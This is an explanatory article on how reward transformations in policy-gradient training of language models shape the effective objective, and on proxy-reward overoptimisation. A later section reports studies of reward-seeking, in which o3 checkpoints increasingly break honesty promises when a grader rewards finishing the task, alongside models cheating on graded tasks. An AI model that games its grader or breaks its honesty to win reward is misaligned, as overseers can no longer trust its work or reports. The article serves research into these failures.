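# How reward transformations change what policy-gradient training optimises, and what this does to proxy-reward failures

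## Policy gradients, proxy rewards and effective rewards

Policy-gradient training is a form of reinforcement learning in which a system produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the outputs that earned high rewards. It is a standard way to train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. Training code usually transforms the reward before using it to update the model. These *reward transformations* may include subtracting an average, dividing by a measure of spread, squashing the reward into a fixed range, or combining it with the rewards of other samples. Some transformations only make training more stable, but others change what the model learns to do, which matters a lot when the reward is an imperfect measure of what the developer wants.

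### Two ways to score a language model

The *policy* is the system being trained, here a language model with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Given a *prompt* $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to every possible *output* $y$ and answers by drawing one output from that distribution. A language model builds its output one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the log-probability of the whole output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues for treating the entire output as a single action, since the reward arrives only once the text is complete. Treating the output this way also keeps the algebra short.

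The reward usually comes from either a reward model or a program that checks the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model is a second network that takes the prompt and the output and returns one number. Developers train it on human judgements of which of two outputs is better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution, and returns 1 or 0.

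Either number is a *proxy reward*, a score that training uses as an imperfect substitute for the designer's goal. The *true reward* would express that goal exactly. Nobody has it, so experimenters often use a stronger reward model or a judge in its place. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how models trained on a learned proxy can drift into long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, or repeat rare tokens that the reward model happens to score highly. An answer checker is also a proxy, because it gives full marks to a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct final answer.

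*Overoptimisation* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones, whereas an overoptimised model has become better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy is flawed.

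### From a reward to an update

The plainest goal is to maximise the average reward for a prompt:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

The sum runs over every possible text, so nobody can compute it, and training needs a form that a few samples can estimate. An identity from calculus supplies one. Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm: $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. The reward does not depend on $\theta$, and therefore

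$$\nabla J=\sum_y R\,\nabla\pi_\theta=\sum_y \pi_\theta\,R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big].$$

The last expression is an average over the policy's own outputs. To follow it, REINFORCE (Williams, 1992) samples an output, finds the direction in parameter space that would make that output more probable, multiplies it by the reward, and takes a small step. Every *policy gradient* method follows this template, raising the log-probability of a sampled output in proportion to some number. The reward function doesn't need to be differentiable, so a pass-or-fail checker can serve as the reward.

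Suppose a policy with a single parameter $\theta$ answers a question correctly with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is currently 0.2. The gradient of the log-probability is $1-p=0.8$ for the correct answer and $-p=-0.2$ for the wrong one. With rewards of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, the expected update is $0.2\times1\times0.8+0.8\times0\times(-0.2)=0.16$. The expected reward is $p$, and its derivative, $p(1-p)$, is also 0.16.

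A handful of samples gives a noisy estimate of that average. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$, typically an average reward, and the difference $R-b$ is the *advantage*. The subtraction leaves the expected update alone so long as $b$ does not depend on which output the policy sampled:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]=b\sum_y\pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta$$

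$$=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so no update can raise all of them at once. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) restate this result by writing the policy gradient as the covariance between the reward and the log-probability gradient, which does not change when a constant is added to the reward. The baseline can differ between prompts and can be random, provided it is independent of the sampled output given the prompt. Han and Hu also show that a constant shift in the reward can change the expected update when training reuses samples from a different policy and clips the weights that correct for the mismatch.

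### What the common algorithms do with the reward

REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of an output's log-probability by the reward, or by the reward minus a running average of past rewards. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) draws several outputs for the same prompt and subtracts from each reward the average of the others. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) subtracts the predictions of a second trained network, the value function. It also stops a token from contributing to the gradient once the token's probability has moved far enough in the desired direction. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) draws a group of outputs for one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This is the standard form of *group normalisation*, though some variants leave out the division.

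Suppose the policy gives four answers to one question and the checker passes only one. The multipliers at the first update on those samples are as follows.

| Method | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 1 | 0 |
| RLOO | 1 | −0.33 |
| PPO, if the value function predicts 0.2 throughout | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Group mean subtracted, no division | 0.75 | −0.25 |
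| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The group mean includes the output's own reward, so it breaks the independence condition on baselines. Han and Hu show that this is harmless with ordinary rewards. RLOO's multipliers are the group-mean multipliers times $G/(G-1)$ for a group of size $G$, here 4/3, and the learning rate can absorb a fixed factor. It cannot absorb the factor from GRPO's division, which varies with the group's rewards.

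### Effective rewards, offsets and effective objectives

The entries in the table are *effective rewards*. An output's effective reward is the number that multiplies its log-probability gradient after all transformations and subtractions. The correct answer received a reward of 1 from the checker in every row, but its effective reward ranges from 0.75 to 1.73.

An *offset* is the same amount added to the reward of every output for a prompt. Adding 10 to both rewards in the one-parameter example makes them 11 and 10. The expected update is still $0.2\times11\times0.8+0.8\times10\times(-0.2)=1.76-1.6=0.16$, but the individual updates are very different. Sampling the wrong answer previously produced no update, but now it produces a step of −2, which makes that answer more likely. This effect cancels only on average over many samples. A length penalty is not an offset, because it changes the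 rewards of different outputs by different amounts.

Effective rewards are *non-centred* when their average over the policy's own samples is not zero. For example, if success earns 1, failure earns 0 and the success rate is 0.2, the average reward is 0.2, so the rewards are non-centred. Subtracting 0.2 from each reward gives 0.8 and −0.2, whose average is $0.2\times0.8-0.8\times0.2=0$.

The *effective objective* is the function whose gradient the expected update follows. Some update rules have none, since a rule can prescribe a direction at every point without those directions being the slope of any one function. For right-or-wrong rewards, Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the choice of multiplier determines which increasing function of the success probability $p$ the training climbs. Plain REINFORCE climbs $p$ itself.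 A rule that keeps sampling until it has a set number of correct answers, and then averages the log-probability gradients of those alone, climbs $\log p$. (GRPO's division leads, in an idealised version, to the arcsine of $\sqrt p$.)

The difference appears when a model trains on more than one question. Take a hard question with $p=0.2$ and an easy one with $p=0.8$, each with its own parameter as before. The slope of $p$ is 0.16 for both. The slope of $\log p$ is $0.16/0.2=0.8$ for the hard question and $0.16/0.8=0.2$ for the easy one, so the second rule's gradient is four times as large for the hard question. Davis and Recht point out that all these objectives have the same optimum when the training set contains only one question, and a model flexible enough to answer everything correctly would reach the same end point under any of them. If a model has limited capacity or its training stops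 early, the end point may depend on the objective.

Some objectives depend on several samples at once. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. *Max@k*, its counterpart for graded rewards, is the expected highest reward among $k$ samples. If a policy's samples are each correct with probability $p=0.2$, its pass@4 is $1-0.8^4$, or about 0.59.

### The KL penalty

Developers often charge the policy for straying from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The *KL penalty* makes the charge proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities, with strength $\beta$:

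$$J_\beta(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula applies whether $R$ comes from a reward model or an answer checker. Lambert reports that many training runs for reasoning models now switch the penalty off.

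The best policy under this objective has a closed form, which *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives in a few lines. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, differentiate with respect to the probability of one output, and set the result to zero. This gives $R-\beta(\log\pi-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+1)+\lambda=0$, and solving for $\pi$ yields

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

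where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all outputs. The optimum is the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(R/\beta)$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads it as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponential as the evidence.

In the running example, suppose the reference policy is correct with probability 0.2 and $\beta=0.5$. The correct answer then has weight $0.2\,e^{2}\approx1.48$ and the wrong one has weight 0.8, so the probability of the correct answer at the optimum is about 0.65. With $\beta=0.1$, that probability exceeds 0.999. The exponential also amplifies errors in the proxy. If the proxy overrates one output by a full point, that output becomes $\exp(1/\beta)$ times too probable relative to the others, which is a factor of 7.4 at $\beta=0.5$.

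The penalty can also go into the reward. Ahmadian and colleagues write the shaped reward as $R-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and apply REINFORCE to it. This reward depends on $\theta$, but differentiating that dependence adds only a multiple of $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$, which is zero. At the optimum in the example, the shaped reward is $1-0.5\ln(0.65/0.2)\approx0.41$ for the correct answer and $0-0.5\ln(0.35/0.8)\approx0.41$ for the wrong answer. Every output therefore has the same effective reward, so the expected update is zero by the baseline identity.

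The penalty's effect depends on whether the code puts it in the reward or in the loss, the function that the software differentiates. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the log-ratio gives an unbiased gradient of the penalised objective when it is in the reward, but imposes no penalty when it is in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that this happens because differentiating the log-ratio at a sampled output leaves $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero. GRPO puts its penalty in the loss but uses a different estimate of the divergence, and *A Comedy of Estimators* finds that the resulting gradient is biased.

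### Bradley–Terry reward models

Reward models learn from comparisons because people can compare two answers much more easily than they can write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain in a statistical survey. The standard model of such comparisons, due to Bradley and Terry, gives each output a positive strength $e^{r}$ and sets its chance of winning to its share of the two strengths. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ leaves a function of the difference alone:

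$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. If the model scores two answers 3 and 2, it predicts that annotators will prefer the first 73% of the time. It predicts the same 73% for scores of 103 and 102, so the comparisons cannot determine what constant has been added to both scores, however many are collected. Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, this constant can be different for every prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore no evidence that the first answer is better.

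Even the size of a score difference depends on an assumption about how reliable the annotators are. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the score difference by a measure of each annotator's reliability. Doubling every difference and halving every reliability leaves these models' predictions unchanged.

The undetermined constant is an offset in the sense above. The baseline identity removes it from the expected update, and it cancels from the KL-penalised optimum because $Z(x)$ contains the same factor. After a nonlinear transformation, this cancellation is no longer guaranteed. For example, scores of 3 and 2 fit the preference data as well as scores of 1 and 0, and both pairs have a gap of 1. Applying $\sigma$ shrinks the gap to 0.07 for the first pair but 0.23 for the second. An answer checker's scale doesn't have this ambiguity, because its zero means a failed answer on every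 prompt.

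## How a proxy reward comes apart from the goal as training proceeds

A proxy reward can guide training well at first but badly later. At first, the policy's outputs resemble those the reward model was trained on, so a higher proxy reward usually means a better output. Each update shifts probability towards outputs that score well, including those that the proxy overrates. As the policy runs out of easy improvements, overrated outputs account for a growing share of the rise in the proxy reward. The true reward peaks and overoptimisation begins when the harm from these outputs cancels the remaining improvements.

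### Measuring the rise and fall

Plotting this curve takes a very large number of judgements of true quality, which would be expensive to collect from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They compared 100,000 pairs of outputs, labelling the output with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score as optimisation proceeded.

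Some runs used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. Others used *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes $n$ outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n changes no parameters, although its effect on the output distribution is the same as that of training on a suitably transformed reward. For both methods, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy, $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$. The gold score $R$, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

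$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

In each formula, $\alpha$ determines the early gain and $\beta$ determines how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

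Setting the derivative of the gold score to zero gives its peak, which for best-of-n is at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. With the illustrative values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, a divergence of 6.25. Best-of-n has a divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples. At $d=5$ the gain is back to zero. For reinforcement learning the peak is at $d=\exp(\alpha/\beta-1)$, which is very sensitive to $\beta$. If $\alpha=1$, halving $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from $d\approx2.7$ to $d\approx20$.

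Larger proxy models had smaller values of $\beta$, so the policy could move further from its starting point before the gold score fell. In the reinforcement-learning runs, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every size of reward model, and only $\beta$ changed. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data gave a substantial improvement, while making four passes over the same data was no better than making one. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence.

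The KL penalty raised the proxy reward the policy could reach at a given divergence but did not change the gold score there, so it worked like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. They could not explain why PPO's own limit on update size seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

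Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline on its own. Suppose that the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and that both have normal distributions with the same variance. Selecting outputs with high proxy rewards then selects equally for quality and for noise, so the true reward rises half as much as the proxy but never falls. It can fall if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but not negligible. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the policy producing outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparison data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length long after it stops helping.

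Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs should reduce this problem. If the coefficients stayed constant, replacing the reward model at $k$ equally spaced points would add $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but did not test it. Their set-up does not capture any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want. The gold and proxy models share an architecture, so they may share mistakes that human judges would notice.

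### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that learns from $M$ comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of $K$ can improve on the reference policy by at most

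$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt.

The bound comes from two limits. First, a policy that stays within $K$ of a reference policy that ignores rewards can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information. Second, the data limit the gain, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and contain no information about any other response. Even a perfect reading of the data therefore gains no more than the expected best of about $2pM$ normal draws, which grows as $\sqrt{\log(pM)}$. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, further optimisation can't gain more true reward and may lose some.

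The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). The peak gold score grew very slowly, in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 40%. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but are less decisive between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. For the smallest proxy the two fitted about equally well ($R^2$ of 0.992 and 0.990), and $\log M$ did slightly better when the labels were noisy. Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the variety of prompts grew along with $M$.

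These experiments confirm that the peak also appears in much newer and larger models, but they don't test the reinforcement-learning curve, because Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. They used best-of-n sampling, and they also reweighted sampled responses by the exponential of the proxy reward, which approximates the KL-penalised optimum. They note that Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2024 for methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model.

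The true reward does not always rise and then fall. It can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, according to an analysis of best-of-n and related methods by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), described in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026). The outcome depends on which outputs the proxy scores wrongly, and some errors are harmless or even useful. A proxy can also stop tracking the goal without any fall in true quality. In one of Wahi's own cases, a revised prompt copied a judge's favoured vocabulary and raised the judge's pass rate for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

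*Better Call Reward* (2026) tests GRPO with a proxy that is easy to tell apart from the goal. The proxy rewards surface features of legal writing, such as case citations and Latin phrases, while the goal is a correct yes-or-no answer on 16 kinds of legal task. The paper describes the resulting reward hacking as strategic abstention. GRPO's group normalisation does not protect against such a proxy, because it preserves the ranking within each group. If an ornate evasion scores higher than a plain correct answer under the proxy, it still gets the higher effective reward. Gao and colleagues' formulas do not apply directly, since they describe PPO against a reward model trained on preferences.

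### Why the path turns harmful at a boundary

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the turn geometrically. They describe each policy by how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later occurrences counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a *polytope*, a flat-faced solid that may have many dimensions. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that state and action. A reward function is therefore a direction in this space, and maximising it means going as far in that direction as the polytope allows.

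The angle between the proxy reward and the true reward measures how well they agree. It is calculated after removing any part of each reward that the policy cannot affect, such as an offset. At 0° the two rewards agree completely, and below 90° a step straight along the proxy's direction also increases the true reward.

A language model that gives one output per prompt is the simplest case, because the frequencies are then the output probabilities. Suppose a model can give a padded, a concise or a wrong answer. The proxy scores them 1, 0.8 and 0, while their true rewards are 0.4, 1 and 0. With the average subtracted, the proxy is (0.4, 0.2, −0.6) and the true reward is about (−0.07, 0.53, −0.47), which puts the angle between them at 47.5°. Starting from equal probabilities and always taking the steepest route up the proxy, the policy passes through these points:

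| Point on the path | Padded | Concise | Wrong | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| No wrong answers left | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

At first the policy moves along the proxy's direction. Padded and concise answers both replace wrong ones, so the proxy and true rewards both rise. Once the probability of a wrong answer reaches zero, the policy is at an edge of the polytope, and it can increase the proxy further only by moving along that edge, replacing concise answers with padded ones. This direction is 79.1° from the proxy and 126.6° from the true reward, so the proxy reward rises more slowly while the true reward falls, eventually below its starting value. In a real language model, the probabilities never quite reach zero, so the path bends gradually.

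The same geometry yields a rule for early stopping. A designer who doesn't know the true reward may still know that it lies within some angle $\theta$ of the proxy. If the next step is at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward could be as large as $\varphi+\theta$, and the step might do harm once this sum exceeds 90°. In terms of quantities that the designer can measure, training should stop when

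$$\frac{\text{increase in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}}<\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert\,\sin\theta,$$

where $\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction. In the example the threshold is $0.75\times0.74\approx0.55$. The proxy rises by 0.75 per unit of distance before the edge and by 0.14 along it, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true reward is at its highest.

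Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the proxy's rate of increase along a path never recovers after slowing, this stopping point is the best choice against the worst true reward within the angle $\theta$. When the true reward is not the worst case, training often stops too soon. Applying the rule to a language model would also require a trustworthy bound on the angle, and a designer who had one would already know a lot about the proxy's errors.

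Karwowski and colleagues optimised proxies in thousands of small simulated environments, including grid worlds, with many pairs of proxy and true rewards. In about 19% of the runs, the true reward peaked and then fell. This figure depends on how they generated the environments and rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often the same decline would happen in language models.

### When a proxy can never be gamed

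In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward function *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Even an imperfect proxy would then be safe to optimise without limit. However, they prove that if the policy may choose its outputs with any probabilities, a pair is unhackable only if both functions rank all policies identically or at least one gives every policy the same value.

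If the directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by any angle, a policy in the interior of the polytope can always take a small step that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. For a language model with one output per prompt, the only useful proxies this leaves are the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus an offset that may differ between prompts. The constant has to be the same for every prompt, since otherwise a policy could gain proxy reward by doing worse on a prompt that matters more to the true reward and better on one that matters less.

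Even when a proxy ranks every output correctly, training can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Suppose the proxy in the example now scores the concise answer 1, the padded one 0.5 and the wrong one 0, which is the right order. A policy that gives the concise answer 45% of the time and the wrong one otherwise earns 0.45 on average under both rewards. Switching to the padded answer every time raises the proxy reward to 0.5 and lowers the true reward to 0.4.

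Skalse and colleagues also show that a proxy can rank policies differently from the true reward and still be unhackable if the designer chooses from a finite list of policies, but policy-gradient training adjusts probabilities continuously. The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but it does not imply that a training run will make it. In about four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' runs, the true reward never fell from a peak.

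### Training that teaches models to pursue the grader's approval

In all of these accounts, the policy comes to exploit the proxy's errors without representing them as errors. Gao and colleagues expected that more capable models might manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their curves might then no longer hold. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for a related disposition, *reward-seeking*, which is the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot detect reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

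The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed the models' beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents about the preferences of its grader and of another authority, such as its users or OpenAI's leadership. The documents for one copy contradicted those for the other, so any difference in how the copies behaved on the same task showed whose preferences the model followed. The researchers used training rather than the simpler method of putting the claims in the prompt because a capable model might have disbelieved them there or recognised a test.

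The main subjects were checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement-learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one task, the model had to break an explicit promise of honesty to finish its work. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, the model broke the promise 40% of the time at an earlier checkpoint and 87% at a late one. When they described a grader that rewarded honesty, the rate fell from 24% to 9%. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

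A second set of experiments used coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the models sided more with the grader as training went on. Behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so a growing tendency to believe documents does not fully explain the trend. Højmark and colleagues also compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

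*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the same effect. This was one person's project on one model family, but it is evidence against reward-seeking being an automatic result of such training.

The content of the training tasks may matter more. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (August 2026) trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find. The model cheated readily on graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that involved no hacking or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot until the researchers told it it would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment.

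Some released models have low cheating rates. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in a December 2026 benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, while several other developers' models had rates above 10%. Low rates are encouraging evidence about behaviour but weaker evidence about motives, because a reward-seeking model may also avoid cheating when it detects that it is being tested for it.

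Other researchers have begun to ask why training makes such traits more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If $s(y)$ is 1 for outputs that show a trait and 0 for the rest, the change in the trait's frequency after an update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[s]=\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{old}}\!\left(s,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\right).$$

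If 10% of outputs contain reasoning about the grader and an update makes those outputs 20% more probable on average, the frequency of this trait rises to 12%, whether or not the reward measures it. The paper's GRPO simulations used the same reward throughout but varied the trait's initial frequency and its correlation with output quality. The equation tracked the trait's frequency closely. A trait absent from all outputs could not spread, however well it would have correlated with reward.

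*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that breaks the change in a trait's frequency into measurable training pressures. The researchers verified it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Working out what the grader rewards is one such strategy, whereas a trick for one kind of task earns reward only on that task.

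A simpler mathematical model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. Differences in task diversity might therefore explain why the effect appeared in o3 and not in Olmo 3, but neither experiment tested this by varying the tasks.

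## Shifting and scaling rewards: what leaves the objective unchanged

The simplest reward transformations add a constant to the reward or multiply the reward by a constant. Developers use them routinely because a learned reward model has no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant once per output does not change the expected update, but adding the same constant at every step of a longer task can change which policy is best.

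### One offset per prompt

Suppose a developer adds an amount $f(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, to the reward of every output. The KL-penalised objective for that prompt becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)+f(x)\big]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=J_\beta(\theta)+f(x).$$

Adding a constant offset to the reward adds a term to the objective that does not contain $\theta$, so the objective changes by the same amount for every policy. The gradient is therefore unchanged at every $\theta$, and exact gradient ascent follows the same path to the same optimum. The offset can also differ between prompts, as long as the policy does not affect which prompts it receives.

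In the earlier example with $\beta=0.5$, adding 10 to both rewards multiplies both answers' weights by $e^{20}$, so the optimal success rate stays at 0.65.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such an offset. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from a reward with normalising sum $Z(x)$ gives the equivalent reward whose normalising sum is 1. In the example, $Z(x)=1.48+0.8=2.28$, so the offset to subtract is $0.5\ln 2.28\approx0.41$, which is also the shaped reward that every output earns at the optimum. They point out that leaving this offset in the reward can make the policy gradient very noisy.

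### Scaling the reward rescales the KL penalty

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant $a$ gives

$$a\,\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}=a\Big(\mathbb{E}[R]-\frac{\beta}{a}D_{\text{KL}}\Big).$$

The optimum is therefore the same as for the original reward with a penalty strength of $\beta/a$. The factor $a$ outside the brackets only lengthens each step, and adjusting the learning rate can offset this. Without a KL penalty, scaling the reward has no other effect.

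Doubling the rewards in the example has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$ to 0.25. The optimal success rate rises from 0.65 to 0.93, and the divergence from the reference policy rises from 0.47 to 1.27. A reported $\beta$ is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the reward. If retraining a reward model doubles its score gaps, the old $\beta$ lets the policy move much further from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping, so a larger reward scale should work like stopping later, possibly after the true reward has peaked.

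Multiplying rewards by a scale $a(x)$ that varies between prompts gives each prompt its own penalty strength, $\beta/a(x)$, and makes it count $a(x)$ times as much in the total objective. GRPO's scaling varies between prompts because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

### How developers set the zero and the scale

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, normalised the reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference policy's outputs. The shift leaves the objective unchanged, while the scaling makes values of $\beta$ comparable across reward models. Some runs also adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence at a target. In those runs the reward's scale matters much less, because a larger scale leads to a larger $\beta$.

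OpenAI shifted the rewards for its InstructGPT models without rescaling them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes adding a constant to the reward model's scores before reinforcement learning, so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI also applied a KL penalty to every token. Rafailov and colleagues interpret subtracting the score of a human answer to the same prompt as a one-sample estimate of $\beta\log Z(x)$. InstructGPT's single constant for all prompts is a cruder correction.

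Other developers set the zero point while training the reward model. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes a loss term that pulls scores towards a normal distribution with mean zero, added because the scores had fluctuated a lot during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar option in TRL, an open-source training library, which penalises average scores other than zero. A penalty that also discourages large scores can shrink the differences between outputs' scores as well as move the zero point, and smaller differences make the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward.

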